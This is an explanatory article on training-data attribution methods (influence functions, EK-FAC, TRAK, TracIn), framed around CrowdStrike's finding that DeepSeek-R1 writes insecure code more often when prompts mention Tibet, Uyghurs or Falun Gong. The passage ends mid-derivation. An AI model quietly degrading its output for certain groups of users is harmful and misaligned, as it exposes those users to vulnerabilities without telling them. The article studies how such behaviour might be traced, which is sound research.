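# Can training-data attribution explain a drop in average output quality?

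## What has to be explained when a model's average quality drops?

Training-data attribution estimates how a machine-learning model's behaviour would change if its developers added, removed or reweighted particular training examples. Researchers built most attribution methods to explain one output at a time, for example by ranking the training documents that made a language model more likely to write a given sentence. Some faults, though, can be seen only by comparing many outputs. A coding model may write somewhat less secure programs, on average, when the prompt mentions a certain group, even though each flawed program looks like the flawed programs it writes for everybody else.

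CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a fault of this kind in DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and that anyone can download. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas such as web development, databases and cryptography. Before each task, it put a short instruction that always began by telling the model it was an assistant that generates code, but had different endings, such as "for a financial institution", "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs". Combining 121 versions of the instruction with the 50 tasks gave 6,050 prompts, and the firm sent each prompt five times, producing 30,250 outputs per model. Another language model scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check these scores, a human annotator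 scored 85 of the outputs by the same scheme.

The result is a *flaw rate*, the share of sampled outputs that contain a severe flaw. The rate was 19% when nothing was added to the instruction and 27.2% when the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. Such a mention is a *trigger phrase*, wording that changes the flaw rate even though it is irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike also found that code was significantly less secure when the instruction mentioned Falun Gong or Uyghurs.

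### The size of the rise

The share of flawed programs rose from 19% to 27.2%, an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline. The firm writes "almost 50%", but because 19% is rounded, the relative rise could be anywhere from 39% to 47%. Each configuration produced 250 outputs, five for each of fifty tasks, so 27.2% means 68 flawed programs. The baseline rate would give 47 or 48. The 20 or so flawed outputs above that number are the *excess flaws*.

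Of every 27 flawed programs for the Tibetan control system, about 19 would have occurred anyway. We can't tell from a flawed program whether it is one of those 19 or one of the other eight. CrowdStrike published two answers to a request for payment-processing code. When the request had no trigger phrase, the answer was secure, but when it mentioned a financial institution in Tibet, the answer hard-coded secret values, handled user data unsafely and was not valid PHP. These two answers can't show that the word "Tibet" caused the flaws, because the model writes vulnerable code about one time in five without any trigger phrase.

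Very small prompt changes can have the same effect. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, altered single characters in coding prompts and ran the models with random choice switched off. When they changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", an older DeepSeek coding model left out the check that stops an archive from writing files outside its own folder. Other edits turned vulnerable code into secure code. The 20 excess flaws are therefore a net figure. The trigger phrase may have added flaws to 20 programs and removed them from none, or added flaws to 40 and removed them from 20.

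The average also doesn't show how the extra failures are distributed across tasks. Twenty extra flawed programs could come from four tasks on which all five samples went wrong, or from twenty tasks with one more failure each. An investigator could study the four tasks in the first case, but would have no particular tasks to focus on in the second. CrowdStrike gives no breakdown by task that would distinguish the two.

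The size of the gap to be explained also depends on the baseline. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes some of the same firm's figures, which The Washington Post reported in September 2025. Answers had flaws in 22.8% of cases when the request was for an industrial control system, and in 42.1% when the Islamic State was to run it. If the 22.8% refers to prompts that name no group, as the wording suggests, then "industrial control system" accounts for 3.8 of the 8.2 points and "Tibet" for 4.4, and the excess shrinks from about 20 programs to 11. Which training documents to look for depends on which of these two gaps is being explained.

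### How solid the finding is

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a commentary on the legal and security site Lawfare, suspects that the published example is cherry-picked. The example is one very specific scenario, and the November publication gives no flaw rate for Taiwan, for Hong Kong, or for Tibet without the control system. The suspicion is fair, because among 121 configurations of 250 outputs each, sampling error alone would push a few well above the average. The September figures partly counter this suspicion, since 42.1% is far from any available baseline, but they come from the same experiment.

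The judge agreed with the human annotator on whether code was vulnerable in 91% of cases, so its error rate is about as large as the rise it is supposed to measure. If its errors fell evenly on all outputs, they would hide part of a real difference but not create one. For example, if the judge correctly classified 91% of flawed programs and 91% of sound ones, measured rates of 19% and 27.2% would correspond to true rates of about 12% and 22%, a wider gap than the published one. Uneven errors could create a false difference, for instance if comments about Tibet in the code led the judge to score more harshly. CrowdStrike does not give the judge's accuracy separately for outputs with and without a trigger phrase, and 85 human scores would be too few to show whether that accuracy differs.

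The firm writes that it "lacks sufficient information" to assess the cause. One possibility it suggests is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad bad side effects. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained the model to write insecure code.

Later results are mixed. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, a 2026 study by an American consultancy, used nearly the same prompt template on five newer models. On one task, an administration console for a US government agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 130% higher than with the neutral prompt. The score of the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro was 5% higher, according to Fox News. These percentages are changes in a score, not in the share of flawed outputs, and Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs because of refusals. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI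 coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that Booz Allen calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment, and that it sells AI evaluation services.

In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested two models from American companies, varying the nationality, gender and experience of the developer being assisted. Across more than 35,000 programs, they found no systematic pattern in security flaws, but correctness changed in opposite directions for the two models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.54 percentage points on average, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B gained between 3.4% and 5.7%. Irrelevant details about people can evidently raise or lower the average quality of code without systematically affecting its security.

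For DeepSeek-R1, a real effect seems likely, but its size is uncertain. Any attribution would be uncertain too, because an attribution method returns a ranked list of documents whether or not the rise being explained is real.

### From training data to a flaw rate

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. Developers set the parameters by *training* the model on text, which is called the *training data*. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, the model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a figure of 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same size from the same company. Developers then *fine-tune* the model on a far smaller set of example answers. After that, in reinforcement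 learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. An odd association with Tibet could enter at any of these stages.

The *loss* measures how wrong a prediction is. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training computes the gradient on a batch of text, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch. Each document therefore makes tiny changes to billions of parameters, on top of the changes from all the other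 documents. Attribution has to reconstruct which document caused which changes, because training leaves no record of this.

When the finished model answers a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called *sampling*, and a text produced this way is a *completion*. The same prompt can yield a secure program in one completion and a vulnerable one in the next. Booz Allen objects to companies testing a coding model only once per prompt before buying it, because a single run is only one sample from the model's distribution over possible answers. The flaw rate is a property of that distribution, and repeated sampling can only estimate it.

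### The counterfactual question

In *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) describe attribution as the question of how a model's behaviour would change if one or more data points were removed from or added to its training set. The direct way to answer is to retrain the model on the changed data and compare the two models. Nobody can do that for each document used to train a large model, so attribution methods estimate the answer.

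Training-data attribution methods take a trained model and one number computed from it, the *target quantity*, and give every training example a score that represents its importance to that number. *TRAK* (2023) sets this out formally. In work on language models, the target is most often the negative log-probability of one given text, but it can also be the loss on an entire test set, which *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes among the behaviours that can be attributed.

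Training is partly random because the starting parameters and the order of the data vary, so two runs on identical data give different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore study how training data shape the distribution of outputs across training runs. *MAGIC* (2025) instead studies how one specific model would have turned out with different training data. CrowdStrike's flaw rate describes many completions from one fixed model, and a method that accounts for variation between training runs does not necessarily account for variation between those samples.

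Methods for estimating the scores fall into three families. Retraining-based methods train many models on different subsets of the data and compare the results. They come closest to the counterfactual, but one of them, Datamodels, required training more than 100,000 small networks. Gradient-based methods, which include influence functions and TRAK, don't train new models. They compare the gradient of the target quantity with the gradient of the loss on each training example, usually with a correction for the curvature of the loss. Similarity-based methods look for training documents that resemble the output, either in their wording or in the model's internal representation of them. These methods take little compute, but Cheng and colleagues point out that a document can resemble an output without having changed it. In tests of whether a method finds the documents that support a known fact,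 the keyword-search formula BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods that work without retraining and found low agreement between those that rely on different kinds of information.

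### One completion or a rate

An attribution method might rank a set of old programming tutorials, all with passwords written into the code, as the top influence on one of the 68 flawed programs for the Tibetan control system. That may be a good explanation of the program, because the model would have been less likely to write it without the tutorials. But the tutorials also contribute to the same mistake in the baseline outputs. If removing them halved every flaw rate, the baseline rate would fall from 19% to 9.5% and the Tibetan rate from 27.2% to 13.6%, and the relative gap would still be 43%.

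Now suppose that the gap comes from news articles that mention Tibet alongside unrest and crime but contain no code. Removing them would lower the 27.2% rate to 19% and leave the baseline unchanged. Yet a search for the documents behind a single flawed program might well rank them below thousands of pages about programming, since that program is probable mostly because of the model's general knowledge of how people write code. Both cases are invented, but they show that a correct explanation of one completion can be useless for explaining the rate. The quantity to explain in the CrowdStrike case is the difference between the rate with the trigger phrase and the rate without it.

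The number of documents responsible may also differ. *LMD3* (2024) uses the term "data attribution hypothesis" for the belief that specific training examples account for a specific behaviour, and notes that this implicitly assumes those examples are few compared with the whole collection. The assumption is reasonable for a distinctive piece of code that the model has partly memorised. But a drop of eight points in a hundred, spread over fifty tasks, could be the combined effect of very many documents that each contributed almost nothing.

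## How do influence functions, EK-FAC and TRAK score a single completion?

An influence function estimates how much a number computed from a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s for models with few parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks. EK-FAC is a way to compute the formula for a large language model, and TRAK arrives at almost the same formula from a different starting point.

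### Reweighting one training example

Let θ be a model's parameters and L(z, θ) its loss on a training example z. The goal of training on n examples is to find the parameters that minimize the average loss, R(θ). The influence function describes how these parameters change when the weight on z increases by a small amount, ε. Koh and Liang derive it as follows.

1. Add the extra weight. The parameters now have to minimise R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Setting ε to 1/n adds a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/n removes z.
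2. The gradient is zero at a minimum. Writing ∇ for the gradient, the new parameters must satisfy ∇R(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0. The result is H dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, where H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of R. Solving it gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ), the rate at which the parameters move as z gains weight.
4. Choose a target quantity f(θ), such as the loss on a test sentence. By the chain rule, f changes at a rate equal to its own gradient times the rate at which the parameters move.

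The influence of z on f is therefore

−∇f(θ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

with every term computed at the trained parameters. Multiplying it by −1/n gives the predicted change in f if z were removed.

The last factor, ∇L(z, θ), is the training gradient. A training step on z would move the parameters in the opposite direction to this gradient. If the model already predicts an example almost perfectly, the gradient is close to zero and the example has almost no influence. Badly predicted examples have large gradients, so outliers can dominate a model. The first factor, ∇f(θ), is the query gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to each parameter. The dot between the factors means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results, so the score is large only if training on z moves the parameters that matter to the target.

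The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training points. It shrinks the parameter change in directions of high curvature, where moving the parameters would sharply raise the loss on other examples, and enlarges it in directions that few other examples depend on. With a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, equal gradients produce changes that differ by a factor of ten thousand.

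Koh and Liang showed why the inverse Hessian matters, using a simple model that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a given 7. This was an artefact, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. With the inverse Hessian included, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful, because they looked so unlike the test image that training on them made the model less confident that it was a 7.

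The sign's meaning depends on the target f. If f is a loss, a negative influence means extra weight on z would lower the loss, and Koh and Liang call z helpful. If f is the log-probability of a completion, a positive influence means z makes the completion more likely. Some papers drop the minus sign so that a high score always means a lower loss. If the completion is a vulnerable program, a "helpful" training document is one that made the vulnerable code more probable.

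### An example with four numbers

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, its training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss on a number z is half the squared error, ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 3. The gradient of the loss on z is θ − z, and the second derivative is 1 for every number, so H is 1.

The influence of 6 on θ is −(3 − 6) = 3. Removing one example out of four means setting ε to −¼, so the predicted change is −0.75 and the predicted new mean is 2.25. The actual mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

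| Number removed | Gradient at θ = 3 | Predicted new mean | True new mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | −3 | 2.25 | 2 |

All the predictions have the right direction and order, but they are too small because removing a number also removes a quarter of the total curvature, while the formula keeps the curvature at 1. Dividing −0.75 by the remaining 0.75 would give the correct change of −1. For the mean of n numbers, the prediction is too small by 1/n of the true change, which is a quarter here and negligible for a million numbers.

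If the target quantity is the loss on the number 5, then at θ = 3 the loss is 2 and its gradient is 3 − 5 = −2. The influence of 6 on this loss is −(−2) × 1 × (−3) = −6, so 6 is a helpful example, and removing it should raise the loss by 1.5. The loss actually rises by 2.5. The error is bigger than before because the formula now makes two linear approximations, one of how the parameter changes with the example's weight and one of how the target changes with the parameter.

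The influences of 1, 2, 3 and 6 on this loss are 4, 2, 0 and −6, which add up to zero. Influences always add up to zero at an exact minimum, because giving every example the same extra weight doesn't move the minimum. So if one document has a positive score, at least one other must have a negative score.

### Why the Hessian is a problem

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter, so for DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, it has about 4.5 × 10²³ entries. The memory needed to store it grows with the square of the number of parameters, and the compute needed to invert it grows with the cube (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*).

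Even with unlimited memory, the inverse might not exist. The derivation assumes that training reached a single lowest point, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training a language model before it gets there, and many parameter settings fit the data about equally well. The loss is then flat in some directions, where inverting would mean dividing by zero, and curves downwards in others.

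Grosse, Bae and colleagues (*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, 2023) therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian G. G treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters and keeps only the curvature that comes from the loss function, which is never negative. They also add a small positive number λ, the *damping*, to the curvature in every direction, so that an inverse always exists. The score then approximates the proximal Bregman response function, a variant of the counterfactual in which the parameters have to stay near their trained values.

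To compute the score, an investigator needs only the product of the inverse and the query gradient, not the whole inverse. They can compute this product once and then compare it with the gradient of each training example. Koh and Liang approximated the product in rounds, starting from the query gradient and improving the estimate with a small sample of training data each time. For a neural network this can take thousands of rounds, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and the process starts again for every query. EK-FAC instead builds one approximation of G that is easy to invert and reuses it for all queries.

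### EK-FAC

EK-FAC stands for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and passes on the results. EK-FAC gives each layer its own block of the matrix and ignores the entries that link parameters in different layers. The blocks are still far too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries.

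For a single token, the gradient for the weight that connects one of a layer's inputs to one of its outputs is the input's value times the gradient at that output. The block is therefore an average of products of inputs and output gradients. The next simplification, from *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015), replaces the average of the products with a product of two averages, as if inputs and output gradients were independent. One average is A, the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs, which has 1,000 rows and columns in the example. The other is S, the covariance matrix of the gradients at its outputs, which has 4,000. Together they have 17 million entries, compared with the block's 16 trillion.

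The block is then the Kronecker product of A and S, a large matrix in which each entry of A multiplies a complete copy of S. Inverting it only requires inverting A and S. Martens and Grosse developed this approximation, K-FAC, to make training faster, and researchers later applied it to attribution.

To estimate G correctly, Grosse and colleagues run the model on real text, sample the "correct" next token from the model's own predictions, and compute the gradients in S for that token. Using the actual next tokens, as in training, would give a different matrix with less favourable properties.

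K-FAC's assumption of independence is crude, and the eigenvalue correction partly reduces the resulting error. An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and its *eigenvalue* is the stretch factor, which here is the curvature in that direction. Pairing each eigenvector of A with each eigenvector of S gives 4 million directions for the example layer, one for every weight. K-FAC takes the curvature in each of these directions to be the product of the two eigenvalues. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) keeps the directions but replaces each product with the average squared gradient measured along that direction. The layer needs only 4 million of these values, few enough to store individually.

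The refitting is especially useful for language models, because the gradient for a text is a sum over its tokens. For a text of T tokens, the average squared gradient would be T times that of a single token if the tokens' contributions were independent, and T² times if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues expect the multiple for real text to lie in between and to differ by direction, because grammatical roles vary almost independently from token to token while the topic persists through the whole text. They fitted A and S as if all tokens were independent, then refitted the eigenvalues with gradients summed over the whole text. This makes the curvature along each chosen direction right on average, but the method still misses interactions between directions.

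In this form, damping only requires adding λ to each eigenvalue. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue. If the average is 1, movement along a direction with a curvature of 0.001 is divided by 0.101 instead of 0.001, so it grows about tenfold instead of a thousandfold. The choice of λ affects which documents rank highest, because it limits how much weight the score gives to directions that the training data barely constrain.

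To compute scores, the investigator expresses the query gradient in terms of these directions, divides each component by its damped eigenvalue and converts the result back. Each training example's score is the dot product of this result with the example's gradient, after adjusting the sign. It isn't obvious in advance that a closer approximation of the curvature gives better scores because, as *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) points out, influence functions may tolerate some errors and be very sensitive to others.

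### One completion, 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Until then, the largest model to which anyone had applied influence functions was an image model with 300 million. For each query they fixed a prompt and a completion, and took as target the log-probability that the model gives to this completion after this prompt:

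f(θ) = log p(completion | prompt)

The log-probability of a completion is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the earlier text. Its gradient describes how the log-probability of that same completion would change if the model's parameters moved slightly.

A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a training text would raise the log-probability of the completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by e (about 2.7). In one query, a user proposes that an AI assistant trade a little harmlessness for a lot of helpfulness, and the assistant refuses because this would encourage a "race to the bottom". The most influential text that Grosse and colleagues show for the 52-billion-parameter model is about designing a cleaning robot's objectives so that it doesn't cause damage. Its score of 0.126 corresponds to a 13% increase in the probability of the refusal.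 For the smallest model, the text they show is about parody and has little in common with the query except the words "race to the bottom". Its score of 0.681 corresponds to nearly doubling the probability.

EK-FAC treats layers separately, so each score is a sum of one contribution per layer. The training gradient is also a sum over tokens, so an investigator can see which passage of a long document accounts for most of its score. But a token's contribution also depends on the text around it, and it is shown on the token before the one the model was learning to predict. For example, when "President George Washington" is influential because the model learns to predict "George", the contribution is shown on "President".

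The study scored only the weights in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token's internal representation separately. It treated the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, as fixed. The MLP layers contain most of the parameters, but the scores miss any influence that works through attention weights. The models studied had only been pretrained, while many of the completions came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. For those completions, the scores indicate why a pretrained model could produce such an answer, but not why the assistant gave that answer rather than another. The omission of later training is a serious gap for DeepSeek-R1, whose fault may come from one of those later stages.

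*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still computes its influence scores with EK-FAC on MLP layers, using the Kronfluence software package.

### TRAK

TRAK begins with logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into the probability of one of two classes. Statisticians have had a good formula since 1981 for the effect of removing one example from such a model's training data. TRAK converts a neural network into a logistic regression so that this formula applies.

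1. Linearise the output. TRAK takes as its output f the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to it. Near the trained parameters, it replaces f with a straight-line approximation based on the gradient of f. The usual training loss, −log p, equals log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which is exactly the loss of logistic regression. The network now behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients.
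2. Project the gradients. Each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. TRAK multiplies it by a matrix of random numbers to get a much shorter list, with a few thousand entries in tests on small image models. By a mathematical result known as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this random projection very probably leaves the dot products between gradients almost unchanged, and the score depends on nothing else.
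3. Apply the formula. Write φ for the projected gradient of the query, φᵢ for that of training example i, and Φ for the table of all the training examples' projected gradients. The score of example i is φ · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on that example.
4. Average over several models. TRAK trains a number of models, each on a random part of the data, and combines their results. This evens out the chance differences between training runs, which the data can't explain.
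5. Shrink small scores to zero. TRAK moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets those that would cross zero to exactly zero. With a threshold of 0.02, a score of 0.05 becomes 0.03, and a score of 0.01 disappears.

The matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian. It has only as many rows as each projected gradient has entries, so it is easy to invert. *TRAK* notes that the score for a single model can also be derived from the influence function by using the Gauss-Newton approximation for the Hessian. TRAK differs from EK-FAC mainly in how it makes the matrix manageable. It compresses the gradients with a random projection but keeps the links between layers. EK-FAC ignores those links and keeps all the weights of the layers it covers.

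The 1981 formula also has a denominator that corrects for the curvature lost when the example is removed. In the four-number example, the equivalent correction is to divide the estimated change by 0.75, which moves the estimate from 2.25 to 2. TRAK leaves out the denominator because it had little effect in practice.

The last step shrinks the scores because earlier work found that the scores of neural networks are often sparse, meaning that each prediction depends on only a few training examples. Where that holds, shrinking removes noise. But if very many documents each contributed a little to a completion, shrinking would erase the contributions an investigator was looking for. The threshold is whichever value best predicts the trained models' outputs in tests, so it need not be high.

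*TRAK* tested a 300-million-parameter language model that fills in missing words. Each missing word is a choice among all the tokens in the vocabulary, so the target was the sum of the log-odds for the missing tokens. The method needs several trained models, which is a problem for anyone who has only one finished model. Intermediate versions saved during a few training runs worked nearly as well in a test on small image models.

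The factor 1 − pᵢ can change which documents a method finds. The gradient of the usual loss, −log p, is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds. If a model predicts a token with a probability of 99%, the loss gradient is therefore a hundred times smaller than the log-odds gradient. A training document's clearest statement of a fact may then add little to the document's score, because the model has learned the fact so well. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tested this on a language model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on invented facts so that the documents that taught each fact were known.

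In one of these tests, 50 documents taught each fact and many others imitated the wording of the questions. A simple dot product of gradients ranked only 1% of the right 50 documents in its top 50. Using log-odds gradients alone raised this to 35%, counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document alone raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%. The facts were artificial and the answers were single tokens, so real documents would probably show a smaller gain. Still, with the same data and model, the choice of which function of the probability to differentiate changed whether the method appeared to work.

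### Simpler scores

The dot product in that test is the simplest gradient-based score. It ignores curvature, which is equivalent to replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix. This makes no difference in the example with four numbers, where the Hessian is 1, but it makes a large difference for a language model. Grosse and colleagues found that the texts ranked highest by plain dot products had no noticeable relationship to the query, whereas those ranked highest by EK-FAC clearly shared words with it.

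*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, the best-known method of this type. In its idealized form, the model trains on one example at a time, and the loss on the query is checked after every step. The influence of a training example is the total fall in that loss over all the steps that used the example. The influences of all the examples add up to exactly the fall in the query's loss from the beginning of training to the end.

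Checking every step would mean replaying the whole of training, so TracIn uses an approximation. A training step on z moves the parameters by the learning rate η (the step size) times the negative gradient on z. The loss on the query therefore falls by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn computes this product at a few saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, and adds up the results:

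score = Σ η ∇L(query, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

where θₜ are the parameters at checkpoint t. On a small network for recognising digits, the approximation for single steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the real changes in loss. The choice of checkpoints matters more. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one, because gradients become small once the loss levels off. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, and would need changing for the more elaborate procedures that developers use for language models.

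TracIn and influence functions measure different things, and they disagree most clearly about duplicates. If a web page appears twice in the training data, removing one copy may change almost nothing, so an influence function gives each copy a low score even when the two together matter a lot. TracIn scores each copy by how much the loss fell when the model trained on it. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it is one for finding out where a behaviour came from, but someone who wants to know what deleting a particular page would do needs the influence function's score.

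*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) expresses each of these methods as the product of a query gradient, a matrix and a training gradient. In a common simplification of TracIn, the matrix is the identity, and in TRAK it is the inverse of a matrix computed from the projected gradients. The paper argues that neither choice reflects how much different parts of a network contribute to attribution, and learns a separate weight for each part instead. It learns these weights by provisionally treating an existing method's top-ranked examples as correct, so that method has to be at least roughly right.

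Representation similarity compares the lists of numbers that a language model computes for the query and for each training document, without using gradients. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) defines three versions, based on the distance between two lists, their dot product and the cosine of the angle between them. For current language models, researchers often use the list at the last token in the final layer. This requires running the model only once on each document, and an ordinary search index can then find the closest matches.

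Such a score measures how similar the model's representations of two texts are. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of retrieval and explicitly makes no claim about training influence. In the tests with invented facts, representation similarity performed poorly throughout. For the Tibetan control system, it would probably return other programs and prompts that look like the query, whether or not they are related to the extra flaws.

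### A number that has a gradient

Influence functions, EK-FAC, TRAK and TracIn all take as input a number f(θ) that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. It can be the log-probability of a completion, but any number with a gradient works, and the training gradients stay the same whichever one an investigator chooses. The scores explain only the chosen number. In a flawed program of 300 tokens, for example, perhaps ten spell out a hard-coded password. The program's log-probability is a sum over all 300 tokens, so most of the score may concern ordinary code.

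Influence functions can be inaccurate when the gradient is unreliable. Koh and Liang trained a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner, with a slope on one side and none on the other. Influence functions greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples, because the second derivative doesn't depend on how close an example is to the corner. When they kept the trained classifier but computed the influences with a slightly rounded version of the loss, the predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.95.

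The 27.2% in CrowdStrike's test comes from a count over 250 programs. A tiny change in the parameters would usually leave all the programs and ratings unchanged, and would occasionally change one program. The count therefore stays flat and then jumps, so it has no gradient that any of these methods could use.

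## How can an average over many outputs be made into a target for attribution?

The influence formula depends on the target only through its gradient, so the target can describe one completion or thousands, as long as it changes smoothly with the model's parameters. CrowdStrike's count of flawed programs does not change smoothly, but several smooth quantities that measure different things could replace it.

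### Targets made from chosen programs

The simplest target is the log-probability of one flawed program, for which attribution scores show which training documents made that program more likely. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still attribute one generated text at a time. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, object that using a single example as the target favours documents that share its wording.

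A document's effect on a single program is also a poor guide to its effect on the flaw rate. *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (2022) notes that when a classifier chooses between two classes, making the wrong answer more likely must make the right one less likely. But a coding task has many possible answers, so a document that makes one vulnerable program more likely may take that probability from another vulnerable program and leave the flaw rate unchanged.

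The second candidate is the summed loss over a set of flawed programs, such as all 68. Its scores show which documents made these programs more likely as a group, so the peculiarities of any one program matter less. But if an investigator takes the programs from a public collection of vulnerable code, the scores also reflect what the programs share with secure code, such as ordinary Python syntax. This problem is smaller for programs that the model sampled itself, and the next derivation shows why.

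A third candidate compares two programs for the same task:

f(θ) = log p(insecure program | task) − log p(secure program | task)

*Contrastive Error Attribution* (2022) used as its target the log-probability of the model's faulty text minus that of a human correction, which was kept as close as possible to the faulty text. Attribution scores for this target show which documents push the model towards the flaw and away from the fix. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction for pairs of sentences that differ only in one grammatical feature or one fact, so that whatever the two sentences share should mostly cancel.

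In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) turned this comparison into an average to explain how often small language models prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. That accuracy has no usable gradient because each pair is either right or wrong, so they replaced it with a smooth loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. A pair with m = 0 has a weight of 50% in the gradient, while a pair with m = 5, which the model already gets right with confidence, has a weight of 0.7%. They averaged this loss over 307 to 462 pairs for each of 15 grammatical phenomena.

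They then removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that did not contain the phenomenon, about 2.5% of the training data, and retrained. Accuracy on other pairs fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. Attributing a smooth average can thus identify documents that affect a pass-or-fail rate, at least for models with 67 million parameters and pairs that linguists had prepared in advance.

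Such pairs are harder to get for code. Two real answers to the same task differ in their names, libraries and structure, and the difference between them includes all of this. An investigator could edit a vulnerable program until it was secure, but the model might never write the result. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, encountered this problem with a small model trained by reinforcement learning to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A target built from occurrences of "QZXBT" in real responses pointed partly in the same direction as the gradient of the word's own tokens, with cosines between 0.11 and 0.30 in three training runs. When Nautiyal instead placed the word artificially at the start of a reply, the cosine was near zero in two runs and −0.11 in the third.

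Comparing pairs of programs also leaves out how often the model writes either one. A document could triple the odds of one program relative to another without visibly changing the flaw rate, if each appears only once in a billion samples.

### The gradient of the flaw rate

The flaw rate itself can be a target, and it needs no pairs. Let x be a prompt, y an output, and p(y | x) the probability that the model writes y. Let v(y) be the judge's verdict, 1 for a severe flaw and 0 otherwise. The expected flaw rate on this prompt is

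F(θ) = Σ p(y | x) v(y)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. For a set of tasks, F is the average over their prompts. A small change in the parameters changes the probability of every possible program a little, so F is smooth even though a count over 250 samples is not. Its gradient follows in three steps.

1. Differentiate the sum. The verdict on a given text is the same whatever the parameters are, so only the probabilities change: ∇F = Σ v(y) ∇p(y | x).
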